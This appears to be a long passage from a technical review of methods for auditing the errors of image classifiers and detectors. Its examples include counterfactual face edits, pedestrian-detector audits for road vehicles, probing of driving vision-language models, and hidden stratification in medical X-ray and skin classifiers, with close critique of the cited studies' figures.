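Editing the attribute in the image tests the counterfactual claim directly, whereas editing the embedding relies on a concept activation vector that may represent something other than the attribute. The result of an image edit still depends on the editing tool and on which other attributes the experimenter decides should change along with the edited one.

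Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, tested a classifier that labels the faces in CelebA as young or old. They used StarGAN, a network that takes a photograph and a list of attribute values and redraws the photograph to match. For people whom the classifier had labelled young, they measured how often a single edit changed the label to old:

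| Edit | Label changes to "old" |
|---|---|
| Add grey hair | 31.8% |
| Add glasses | 0.2% |
| Remove makeup | 0.0% |

Grey hair changed the label for 58.0% of the men and 18.1% of the women. An engineer who found that the classifier mislabels many young men with grey hair would therefore have good reason to suspect that the hair caused the errors.

The main weakness of this test is that the editing tool may change other attributes too. StarGAN treats age as either "young" or "old", so it can make a person who is nearly old look slightly younger or older even when the requested edit concerns something else. Bjøru and colleagues warn that this is especially harmful for misclassified images. If the model was close to the right answer, a small accidental change in age can correct the label, and the engineer will attribute the correction to the requested edit. The images edited to show grey hair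 were also of poorer quality, probably because few people in the data have grey hair.

In another row of the table, adding glasses changed the label only 0.2% of the time, so the effect of the grey-hair edit is not a general side effect of redrawing faces with StarGAN. It may still be partly due to the poor quality of the grey hair. An engineer can check for this side effect in her own errors by having the tool redraw each image with its attributes unchanged and counting how often the prediction changes.

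The researchers checked their edits only by eye, and some results from their second classifier, which predicts attractiveness, look suspicious. When they added beard stubble to young women the classifier had labeled unattractive, the label changed to attractive for 13.9% of them. A side effect of the edit seems at least as likely to explain this as the stubble itself.

### Attributes that depend on one another

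If a young woman were old, she might also have grey hair. An edit that makes her face old and leaves her hair brown creates a person who may be rare in reality. Bjøru and colleagues therefore use a causal model, a diagram of which attributes influence which, with probabilities attached. They change one attribute, work out how likely each combination of the dependent attributes would then be for this person, and create an edited image for each combination. The probability that the edit changes the label to $y'$ is

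$$\sum_{d} P(d)\;\mathbf{1}\big[h(x_{d}) = y'\big]$$

where $d$ is a combination of values for the dependent attributes, $P(d)$ is its probability after the change, and $x_d$ is the edited image. The bracket counts as 1 if the classifier $h$ gives that image the new label, and as 0 otherwise.

In the paper's causal model, hair colour and glasses depend on age, so making one woman old gives four possible images, with or without grey hair and with or without glasses. The classifier still labels her young if she has neither, but labels her old in the other three images. These three have a combined probability of 12.1% under the causal model, so that is the probability that making her old would change the label. If the model instead treats the attributes as independent, her hair and glasses stay the same, and the probability is zero.

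The effect also appeared in a group of young women without makeup whom the second classifier had called unattractive. Adding makeup changed the label for 41.0% of them when the shape of the nose and eyebrows could change with it, and for 35.3% when the shape stayed fixed. The 41.0% figure estimates what would happen if these women wore makeup, including its effect on how their noses and eyebrows look. The 35.3% figure is closer to what an engineer needs to tell whether the classifier responds to the makeup itself.

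The first figure depends on the diagram being correct. The researchers let a language model decide the direction of some arrows, and they admit that the arrow from gender to smiling may not describe a direct cause. They also calculated the range of results across all causal models that use this diagram and fit the data, which was 40.1% to 44.2% for makeup. Because these models share the same diagram, the range doesn't account for wrong arrows.

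Edits and concept vectors can give very different results. For women whom the classifier had called unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995, which suggests that adding them would nearly always raise the classifier's score for "attractive". But editing them into the photographs changed the label for only 3.4% of the young women. Part of the gap arises because TCAV counts any increase in the classifier's score, however small, while an edit counts only if it changes the label. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV also picks up other attributes that tend to accompany arched eyebrows.

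### New images

New photographs avoid the side effects of editing, and the best design takes them in pairs, with and without the attribute. Suppose an engineer photographs 50 volunteers at night, each in a dark coat and then in a pale one at the same spot. If the detector misses 14 people only in the dark coat and 3 only in the pale one, the coat very probably matters, since chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about once in 80 such experiments. Counts of 5 and 4 would give no sign that it matters. Unpaired photographs show only whether errors are more frequent when the attribute is present.

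Even this weaker check disproves many explanations. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to explain the errors of a model that detects objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where the model does badly. The groups came from Domino, from a similar clustering method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the errors.

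The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
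| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on it were still wrong. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was not statistically significant. Three students saw each group, and all three described it in the same way for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two clustering methods. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how such methods select images. Suppose a model misses the broccoli in 20 of 400 pictures of broccoli on pizza. A method that looks for errors may show exactly those 20, and "broccoli on pizza" will fit all of them, although the model got the other 380 right.

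The study used images from the same test set that the clustering methods had searched, so it didn't show whether the weaknesses would recur in newly collected data. It also used CLIP to help find the matching images, which may have favoured Domino because Domino uses CLIP too.

### Repairing the model

If an attribute caused the errors, a repair aimed at it should reduce them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a repair method that edits each image until the classifier changes its label. A "teacher" then decides whether the relevant feature has changed. If a classifier switches from "serious" to "smiling" because a copyright tag appeared in the corner, the teacher sees that the person is still serious. The method then adds the edited image to the training data with the label "serious" and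 retrains the classifier.

This partly solves the problem of unknown faults, because the teacher doesn't have to suspect the tag beforehand. In most experiments, though, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the false link, so its judgements were unusually good. A human teacher also improved the classifier in a test on simple squares.

The researchers measured accuracy separately for each class with and without the misleading attribute, and averaged the four results. They also tried adding edited images that did not target the classifier's weaknesses. For three of their five datasets, the accuracies were:

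| Task and misleading attribute | Original model | Untargeted edits | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |

The middle column is essential because, for smiling, untargeted edits produced about two fifths of the improvement. A team that compared only the original and repaired models would give the diagnosis too much credit. Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that answered at random, which ruined the model. This control is less informative because random answers add wrong labels to the training data, which themselves harm the model.

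A failed repair doesn't rule out the attribute as the cause. When the researchers replaced their editing method with either of two older ones, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1%, although the background was certainly the problem. A repair can also succeed by fixing something other than the attribute. The researchers' method improved models even when the data contained no planted link, and they think it removed other misleading clues that nobody had identified.

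To test one named attribute, the engineer should compare several repairs that each add the same number of training images. To check whether dark coats caused the errors, she could retrain one copy of the detector with 1,000 new pictures of dark coats by day, another with 1,000 of pale coats at night, and a third with 1,000 of random pedestrians. If the second copy improves more than the others at detecting people in dark coats at night, the problem was probably the darkness of the scene. She has to measure this on new images, because the old test images may contain the same misleading correlations as the training data.

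### What to report

Readers can judge a claim about what caused an error only if the report includes a few basic facts. The entries on the right are for the invented example of pedestrians in dark clothes, and assume that the team searched nine attributes and took the paired photographs.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute source | Whether people or a model assigned the values, and which model | People labelled clothing and time of day |
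| Label quality | How many labels somebody checked for each value, and how many were right | 57 of 60 "dark" labels and 59 of 60 "other" labels |
| Base rate | How often the attribute comes up with errors and with correct predictions | 28% of misses, 8% of detections |
| Number of groups searched | All candidate groups, including those that looked normal | 162 |
| Intervention result | What changed, what stayed fixed, and how many predictions changed in each direction | 50 people photographed at night in both coats: 5 missed only in the dark coat, 4 only in the pale one |

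## Auditing perception in road vehicles

A vehicle's perception model has to work throughout the vehicle's operational design domain, so an audit takes its attributes from that domain. If the domain is city streets by day and night at up to 50 km/h, the audit needs attributes for lighting and for the distance, age and clothing of the people the car will meet, as well as how much of them is hidden. Herrmann and colleagues proposed such lists for road users in 2022, and Gannamaneni and colleagues based the attributes for their weakness detector on them.

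Safety standards are one reason to organize an audit this way. Gannamaneni and colleagues cite ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence and safety in road vehicles, along with guidance for aircraft and railways. They write that these documents stress complete, good-quality data, usually with reference to an operational design domain. The researchers expect developers to need evidence for a safety argument about that domain. A table of miss rates for hidden, distant or dark-clothed pedestrians would be such evidence. But the paper doesn't match its results to any particular requirement, so it doesn't show that this kind of audit would satisfy the specification.

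### Counting the errors of a detector

A classifier gives one answer per image, so each error belongs to an image. A detector draws many boxes in one image, and the auditor first has to match them to the boxes that annotators drew. Two boxes commonly count as a match if their intersection over union is above 0.5. An annotated pedestrian without a match is a miss, and a predicted box without a match is a false alarm.

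An auditor can look up the attributes of a missed pedestrian because the person is annotated, but a false alarm has no annotated object. If the detector mistakes a pile of snow for a pedestrian, "dark clothing" and "adult" don't apply, and the auditor would need a list of everything else that can appear in a street. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore limit their audit to misses.

Counting per object also makes chance findings more likely than they would be if the pedestrians were independent samples. Ten people in one dark photograph share the same lighting and camera, so the detector may well miss several of them for the same reason. An engineer who splits the data to confirm that the detector does worse on a group should keep all the pedestrians from each image, and preferably from each drive, in the same half.

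### One audit from start to finish

Gannamaneni and colleagues audited three models. They tested the first, a Faster R-CNN pedestrian detector, on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100k. They tested the second, the segmentation model SETR, on 3,475 images from Cityscapes. These included the training images, so SETR had probably been trained on most of them and would do worse on new streets. They tested the third, a railway model supplied by an industrial partner, on 8,500 images from RailSem19, a public collection of rail scenes. They knew little about how the partner had trained it, except that the training data included RailSem19.

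**Choosing attributes.** The list of attributes contained gender, skin colour, age, clothing colour, blur and size in the image. For BDD100k they added whether the pedestrian was hidden, and for the rail images whether the person was a construction worker. They left out lighting and weather. Distance was represented only by size, and they removed the smallest pedestrians before the search, partly because size affects errors so strongly that it would have dominated the results. Removing them helps reveal other weaknesses, but it means the audit can't support a claim about distant pedestrians.

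**Generating labels.** They cut each pedestrian out of the image and let CLIP label the crop. The table shows the share of correct labels, as estimated from their hand checks, for attributes that appear in the results:

| CLIP's label | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blurry | 48% | 95% | 84% |
| Dark clothing | 76% | 65% | 82% |
| Dark skin | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| Young | 69% | 56% | 42% |
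| Adult | 95% | 99% | 97% |

**Finding groups.** These are the five groups the search returned for each model, ordered by corrected error rate. The averages in the top row are calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

| BDD100k (average 5.7%) | Cityscapes (average 1.5%) | RailSem19 (average 64.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not blurry, hidden: 22.1% | Adult, dark skin: 10.5% | Young, dark skin: 100% |
| Not blurry, dark clothing: 21.0% | Dark skin, dark clothing: 9.2% | Young, not blurry: 91.0% |
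| Not blurry, adult: 14.7% | Female, dark skin: 9.0% | Dark skin, dark clothing: 88.2% |
| Not blurry: 12.6% | Dark skin, not blurry: 7.8% | Young, not a construction worker: 87.2% |
| Not blurry, male: 12.6% | Dark skin: 5.9% | Young: 86.6% |

Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that the method finds safety-relevant weaknesses that people can understand. The groups it reports are easy to understand, but several may not exist.

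**Before and after the correction.** The paper gives uncorrected error rates for CelebA but not for these three models. An auditor can estimate them by running the correction for wrong labels backwards, using the label precisions, the average error rate and the size of the group:

| Group | Average | Before correction (estimated) | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, not blurry | 5.7% | About 7% | 12.6% |
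| Cityscapes, dark skin | 1.5% | About 3.7% | 5.9% |
| RailSem19, young | 64.4% | About 70% | 86.6% |

The first row is the most doubtful, because it would be strange if sharp pictures of pedestrians were harder for a detector than blurred ones. The cut-off for a weak group was 1.5 times the average, or 8.6%, so this group would not have qualified before the correction. The correction had a large effect because CLIP's blur labels are nearly uninformative here. The precisions of "not blurry" and "blurry" are 0.48 and 0.71, so the denominator of the formula is only 0.19. Raising both precisions by one standard deviation would give a corrected rate of roughly 10%, and lowering both by the same amount would give roughly 24%. All five BDD100k groups depend on this label.

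In the rail results, subtracting the reported gap from the corrected error rate gives the same average, 64.4%, for each of the first four groups in the paper's list. For young people with dark skin, the corrected rate is 100% and the gap is 46 points, which would put the average at 54%. The formula probably returned an error rate of about 110%, which the researchers capped at 100%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so that result would mean that the label precisions are wrong for this group or that the two models' mistakes are related.

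The Cityscapes result looks more reliable, because people labelled "dark skin" had more than twice the average error rate even before the correction. Still, 45% of these labels were wrong. Cityscapes images are fairly grey, as the researchers note, so shade may both lead CLIP to label people "dark skin" and make them harder to segment. The audit can't separate skin colour from shade, because its attribute list doesn't include lighting.

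Before collecting new images of the weak groups, a developer could go through the errors by hand, because there are few of them. Judging from the group sizes, the BDD100k audit covered about 2,200 pedestrians and the Cityscapes audit about 7,500, which works out to roughly 130 and 110 errors. Two people could label skin colour, clothing and lighting for all of these in a day, along with a random sample of the other pedestrians for comparison.

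For BDD100k, the developer should then drop the blur attribute, add time of day and repeat the search. The annotations already mark which pedestrians are hidden, so she can compare their miss rate with everyone else's without using CLIP. For Cityscapes, if the difference in skin colour remains among people in similar light, she has found a serious fault and should collect images of people with dark skin in many kinds of light. The rail model fails on nearly two thirds of the people in the audit, so its developers should first find out why it does so badly overall.

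### Which misses are dangerous

The search treats every missed pedestrian as equally important. A car that overlooks someone on a distant pavement may have plenty of time to correct the mistake, whereas overlooking someone ten metres ahead can kill them. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, which dates from 2022, separates such cases by the distance a car needs for an emergency stop:

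$$d = d_s + d_v + \left\lceil \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \right\rceil + \lceil v\,t \rceil$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the processing time (0.4 seconds), $\mu$ the friction between tyres and road (0.3, which suits a slippery road) and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms are a safety margin of 2 metres and the 4 metres from the car's rear axle to its front. The brackets round up to whole metres. At 30 km/h this gives 2 + 4 + 12 + 4 = 22 metres. A person at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in Cityscapes images. The paper counts clearly visible pedestrians at least this tall as foreground and treats them as the safety-critical ones.

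The standard benchmark covers pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, most of whom are in the background. To see whether this matters, the researchers trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four designs. Both scores in the table average the miss rate over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image. The right-hand column covers only the foreground and counts only false alarms that are unrelated to any pedestrian.

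| Design | Standard score | Foreground score |
|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| DLA | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| ResNet-50 with CSP | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 with feature pyramid | 11.6% | 1.9% |

HRNet is best on both scores, but the other three models rank in a different order on each. A team that chose between DLA and the feature pyramid by the standard score would pick the one that misses more people in front of the car. The confidence intervals for the two models' foreground scores barely touch, so random differences in training probably don't explain the reversal. But the foreground contains only 348 pedestrians, and a difference of 0.9 points is about three people, so another set of streets could produce a different order.

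The researchers also looked for the highest confidence threshold at which each detector misses the fewest foreground pedestrians. Seven of the 44 detectors missed at least one even at a threshold of 0.01, which accepts almost any box. Of the rest, the best produced 0.48 unrelated false alarms per image at its threshold, or about one for every two images. A detector that found all 348 pedestrians could still miss up to about 0.9% of such pedestrians in general, because the sample is too small to rule that out.

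This definition of danger needs two changes before an audit relies on it. First, the height limit should vary with speed. At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres, so the limit should fall to about 93 pixels, and many background pedestrians would become critical. Second, the definition should not leave out everyone who is substantially hidden. A child who steps out from behind a parked van eight metres ahead falls into the category for people hidden by their surroundings, although she is in more danger than most people in the foreground.

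An auditor could combine the two approaches by recording whether each pedestrian, hidden or not, is within the stopping distance. Suppose one weak group has 40 misses, two within that distance, and another has 12 misses, nine within it. The team should start with the second group, even though the first ranks higher by total misses. The number of misses within the stopping distance will often be small, so the report should give the counts as well as the weighted score.

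### Describing false alarms

A false alarm can cause a crash by making a car brake for nothing. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* sorts false alarms by position. Some boxes are centred on a real pedestrian but are the wrong size, and others overlap a pedestrian too poorly to count as a match. The rest, which the paper calls ghost detections, are the most disruptive because there is no pedestrian nearby. These categories identify the worst false alarms but don't describe what the model mistook for a person.

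Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, tried to describe the mistaken object automatically. They cut out each region that a segmentation model had labelled "person" and gave it to a second, general-purpose detector. If this detector found no person in the patch, they counted the patch as a false alarm. A captioning model then described the patch, and they compared it with the three most similar false alarms. They called the error systematic if

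$$\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 - \sigma_3 \ge 0.35$$

where $\sigma_1$ measures how well the caption fits the neighbouring patches, $\sigma_2$ how similar the neighbours' captions are, and $\sigma_3$ how close the caption is to the concept "person". The method needs no annotations, so a developer can run it on any amount of recorded video.

Applying the method to two models trained on BDD100k showed that both had labelled patches of snow and parts of cars as "person", and metal objects and car parts as "bicycle". These descriptions suggest a repair, such as adding winter scenes with correctly annotated snow.

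The evidence for any one description is limited. The second detector distinguished false alarms from correct detections with only 65% to 75% accuracy on BDD100k, so some of the "false alarms" were probably people it had missed. Human evaluators agreed with the method's final decisions in 68% to 95% of cases, depending on the models and the class. The captions could also be wrong. One recurring caption mentioned reflections in water, but the evaluators saw that the reflections were on car bonnets.

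The BDD100k test also used images on which the models had been trained. When Singh and colleagues used ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, their evaluators found only random errors. If the models often mistook snow for people, the error would probably have appeared in ACDC's snowy scenes too, so the pattern may be specific to a few BDD100k images. Singh and colleagues don't report how many patches of snow they found.

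### Finding reliance on the surroundings

A detector can also find pedestrians through a spurious correlation, for instance with the zebra crossing they are walking on. An ordinary heat map does little to reveal this, because for detectors it often just resembles the predicted box.

L-CRP, a method from 2023, splits the heat map by concept. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, start from the class score of a single box and pass it back through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

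$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to it, and $z_j$ is the sum of all such contributions. They treat each channel of a layer as a concept, and people name it by looking at the image regions for which it was most relevant. By passing back the relevance of one channel at a time, they get a separate heat map for each concept. The share of a concept's positive relevance that lies outside the object is its *context score*, from 0 to 1.

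In everyday photographs, the YOLOv6 detector relied on dog features to find frisbees. Painting the dog out of one picture made the detector miss the frisbee. Leaving the dog in and switching off the network's dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6%. The first result is more striking, but it comes from a single image, and painting out a dog changes other things too.

They also found that the detector relies on people to detect surfboards more than the reverse. In the training data, 97% of pictures with surfboards also show a person, while only 5% of pictures with people show a surfboard. Switching off three background channels made the detector miss some surfboards. Before an audit, a developer could count how often objects appear together in the training data to guess which ones a detector will tie to their surroundings.

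To check the context scores, Dreyer and colleagues replaced or faded the backgrounds of 60 detections and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. Across the four models they tested, these changes had a correlation of 0.69 with the context scores. Scores based only on where a channel was active had a correlation of 0.65, but overestimated the use of context much more. One of the four models was trained on Cityscapes, but the paper's named examples all come from ordinary photographs. Whether pedestrian detectors rely on crossings, pavements or parked cars remains to be tested with this method.

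L-CRP explains a box that the detector has drawn, so it suits false alarms and correct detections better than misses. For a missed pedestrian, an engineer could apply it to a candidate box that the detector discarded for its low score. If there is no such candidate, she could check whether similar pedestrians that the detector found had a clue, such as a crossing, that the missed one lacked.

### Information that is missing or unused

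Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which answer questions about the scene in words. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and a language model turns those numbers into an answer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a model can fail. In a *perceptual failure*, the information needed for the answer doesn't reach the model's last layer. In a *cognitive failure*, it does, but the model still answers wrongly.

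To tell them apart, the researchers built sets of simulated street scenes that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present. They made 500 images of each kind at each of up to six distances from 5 to 50 metres. For every layer of a model, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of scene using the model's internal values. They used five models, one in two versions, all with fewer than four billion parameters because the computers in cars can't run larger ones.

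A linear probe can overlook information stored in a more complicated form. This doesn't matter in the last layer, because the model chooses its next word by applying only a linear step to that layer's values, so information that a linear step can't extract can't affect the answer.

| Question | Close to the car | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | Almost always readable at 5 to 20 metres | Less readable at 30 to 50 metres |
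| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | Becomes readable in the middle of the language model | Lost from about 20 metres |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | Readable in the vision encoder of some models, mostly from the layout of the image | Close to chance from 20 metres |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Partly readable in some vision encoders at 5 metres, then fades | Not readable to a useful degree |

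When the blinker is at short distances, the vision encoder keeps a rough layout of the image but doesn't represent "left blinker on" as such. The language model recovers the answer from this layout, and the probe's accuracy rises from about 10% to 90% within one or two of its layers, on a scale where 0% is guessing. At longer distances, the layout is too coarse for the language model to recover the answer.

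Most of the loss with distance occurs in the vision encoder, which processes the image before the model takes the question into account. The language model can make up for some of it. In one model, Ovis2.5, the probe's accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model, but remained lower than for nearby pedestrians.

By the formula above, a car at 50 km/h on a slippery road needs 45 metres to stop, so most of the range in which the models' information about pedestrians weakens is within its stopping distance. The test probably understates the problem, since the researchers avoided night scenes for every question except the one about blinkers.

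The names of the two types of failure can mislead a developer about what to repair. Some vision encoders partly capture which way a nearby pedestrian is walking, but this information is lost by the last layer. This counts as a perceptual failure, but the main bottleneck is reportedly the language model, so a better camera or vision encoder might not help. The developer should therefore record the layer where the information disappears as well as the type of failure.

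Training on driving data didn't remove the problem. DriveFusionQA, a model adapted to driving, showed broadly the same pattern in its internal values as the general models.

Theodoridis and colleagues also checked that the models use the directions the probes found. When they shifted a model's internal values along the direction for "person", its description of the scene no longer mentioned the person and otherwise stayed accurate. This worked for every concept except direction of movement. Probes trained on simulated scenes also did very well in most cases on real photographs of pedestrians at about 5 metres. That supports the findings for people close to the car, but nobody tested the probes on real pedestrians at 30 or 50 metres, where the result matters most.

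### Use outside research

Researchers at the carmaker Opel and the suppliers Bosch and Valeo co-wrote the studies on dangerous misses, false alarms and vision-language models, respectively. Public money paid for some of the work, including the weakness detector, which was funded by a German project on driverless regional trains.

However, their tests used public datasets and simulated scenes. The rail model comes closest to an industrial system, because the partner had trained it on a large private collection, but the researchers tested it on public images and don't report whether the partner changed anything as a result. These studies therefore provide no evidence that manufacturers rely on such audits when deciding whether to release a vehicle, that regulators accept them, or that crash investigators use them.

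Each group would also need something that the studies don't supply. A manufacturer or regulator has to know how the whole vehicle behaves, since a car may detect a pedestrian with its radar or in the next frame after the camera model misses them in one image. A crash investigator has to explain a single error in a recorded scene. If an audit found that the model often missed people in dark clothes, the investigator would have a hypothesis, but testing it would require the original recording and the exact version of the software.

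## Auditing medical image classifiers

Hospitals usually keep the scan or photograph used in a wrong diagnosis, so an auditor can run the classifier on it again. Attribute labels are harder to get than for street scenes, because many of the attributes take medical training to recognise.

Some attributes are clinical signs that a doctor would look for, such as an irregular pigment network in a mole. Others describe the patient, including sex, age and skin type. The rest are acquisition conditions, which cover how the picture was taken and what else is in it, such as the view, blur, hair across the skin, or a treatment device. A nurse can retake a blurred photograph, but if a classifier fails on dark skin, its developers have to change the classifier. The kinds can be hard to tell apart, since skin can look dark in a photograph because of the patient's skin type or the lighting.

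### Why expert labels are scarce and disputed

Labeling an irregular pigment network requires training, whereas almost anyone can check whether a pedestrian's coat is dark. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked two dermatologists to describe the differences between pairs of skin images. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so at that speed the 960 pairs in the main analysis would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

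Large public collections of medical images are often not labelled by hand. The labels of ChestX-ray14, a widely used set of chest X-rays, come from the text of radiology reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images labelled as diseased show the patient after treatment.

Experts also disagree about how to label images. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compared the "abnormal" labels in a set of bone X-rays with a radiologist's second reading. The original labels marked as abnormal 92% of the images in which he found a fracture, but only 60% of those in which he found degenerative joint disease. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that matter little to the patient, so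 the disagreement may be about what to report. A classifier trained on these labels also did worst on degenerative disease. An auditor can't tell from this whether the classifier failed to detect the disease or learned from the labels to treat it as normal.

### Chest drains and hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for cases where a single label covers several subgroups that the dataset doesn't record. A classifier can fail on one subgroup while its average performance stays high. Their hip-fracture classifier found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about 7 of the 12 fractures the classifier missed.

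They found this by having a radiologist label the kinds of fracture in the test set, which works only for kinds that somebody thought to list. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), the radiologist instead looked through the errors of a ChestX-ray14 classifier. He noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and then labelled the drains throughout the test set.

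| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, and the doctors treating those patients already knew about the condition. The classifier was worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed pneumothorax can be fatal.

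The researchers also clustered the images by the classifier's internal values. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors, so clustering could have led an auditor to the same attribute. They found no comparable split in the bone X-rays.

This is strong evidence of an association, but patients without a drain may also have a smaller pneumothorax that is harder to detect. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) helps to separate the two explanations. Its classifiers gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax, and the size of a pneumothorax can't explain that. (The paper also reports that the worst-performing groups of healthy patients had fewer drains than average. One would expect more, so this may be a slip.)

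Auditors can sometimes test the effect of acquisition conditions more cleanly. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a study of a skin-cancer classifier approved for sale in Europe. The investigators compared its output before and after they marked patients' skin with surgical ink. The lesion stayed the same, so a consistent change in the output must come from the ink or from small differences between the photographs.

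Drains can also distort comparisons between patient groups. If more men than women in a test set have drains, a classifier that relies on them may appear to work better for men. *Slicing Through Bias* therefore also compared men and women with drains equally common in both groups. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* used the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group.

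Neither remedy works for a condition that nobody recorded, such as a subtle difference between two X-ray machines. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering images by a network's internal values may also miss such a condition, because training pushes networks to ignore these differences.

### Two clinical tests of conceptual counterfactuals

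Abid and colleagues tried their search on two medical classifiers. The search adds or removes concepts in a classifier's embedding to correct the label. Neither test included the comparisons needed to interpret the results, which look striking at first.

**Skin conditions.** The researchers trained a ResNet18 to distinguish 114 skin conditions in the Fitzpatrick17k collection. To the 168 general concepts they added eight relevant to skin photographs, including dark skin type, hair, zoom and several kinds of blur. They learned most of these from only 25 pairs of images. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin types and 24 of the darkest. In 23 of 24 misclassified images of dark-skinned patients with this condition, "dark skin type" was among the three most negative concepts, meaning that removing it was among the changes the search relied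 on most to restore the right label.

All 24 patients had dark skin, and the search can't add a concept it detects as already present, so a positive score was almost impossible. But the high rank was not guaranteed, and it suggests that the classifier associates this condition with lighter skin, which would fit the training data.

The classifier might still have misdiagnosed these patients if their skin had been lighter. Its overall accuracy was only 20%, so it also misdiagnosed most light-skinned patients. For example, if it recognised this condition in 30% of light-skinned patients and in no dark-skinned ones, and the cases were otherwise alike, lighter skin would have prevented about 7 of the 24 errors, although the search attributed 23 to skin type. The paper does not report the recognition rate for either group, or any search on correctly classified images.

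The number 24 is also odd because the paper uses it both for the dark-skinned training images with this condition and for the misclassified test images. The researchers put a random 80% of the collection into training, so 24 training images should go with about six test images. One of the numbers may be wrong, or the search may have included training images.

For other conditions, the search attributed errors on single photographs to blur, hair or too little zoom. The researchers had created their zoom examples by cropping, so they could have tested the zoom explanation by cropping the photograph and running the classifier again, but they don't report doing so.

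The second classifier detected pneumothorax in chest X-rays. Its training images, from the US National Institutes of Health, were all frontal views. The researchers tested it on images from Stanford and chose 150 lateral (side) views that it misclassified. The concept "lateral view" had the largest negative score in all 150.

This sounds like 150 confirmations, but it may be closer to one. The researchers normally cut a network just before its last layer. If they did so here, the pneumothorax score is a weighted sum of the values in the embedding:

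$$s(z - a\,c) = s(z) - a\,(u \cdot c)$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, $u$ contains the last layer's weights, $c$ is the direction for "lateral view", and $a$ is the amount removed. The sign of $u \cdot c$ is the same for every image, so removing "lateral view" either always raises the pneumothorax score or always lowers it. It can help with missed cases or false alarms, but not both. The 150 errors would then have to be all missed cases or all false alarms, and the search would have found the same property of the classifier each time.

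If removing "lateral view" raises the scores of missed cases, it also raises the score of every pneumothorax that the classifier correctly detected in a lateral image. So the search might also return "lateral view" for many of those images, at least where the classifier was unsure. The paper doesn't report running the search on these images.

The search also had few alternatives, because the paper names only six concepts for this test: lateral view, one type of frontal view, two other diseases, gender and age under 24. The collection already records the view, so an auditor could have compared error rates for frontal and lateral images without any concept vectors. Hospitals often take both views in one visit, which allows a better test. If the classifier detects a pneumothorax in the frontal image but misses it in the lateral one, the view is a much more convincing explanation. The classifier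 could still have missed it because less of the pneumothorax is visible from the side.

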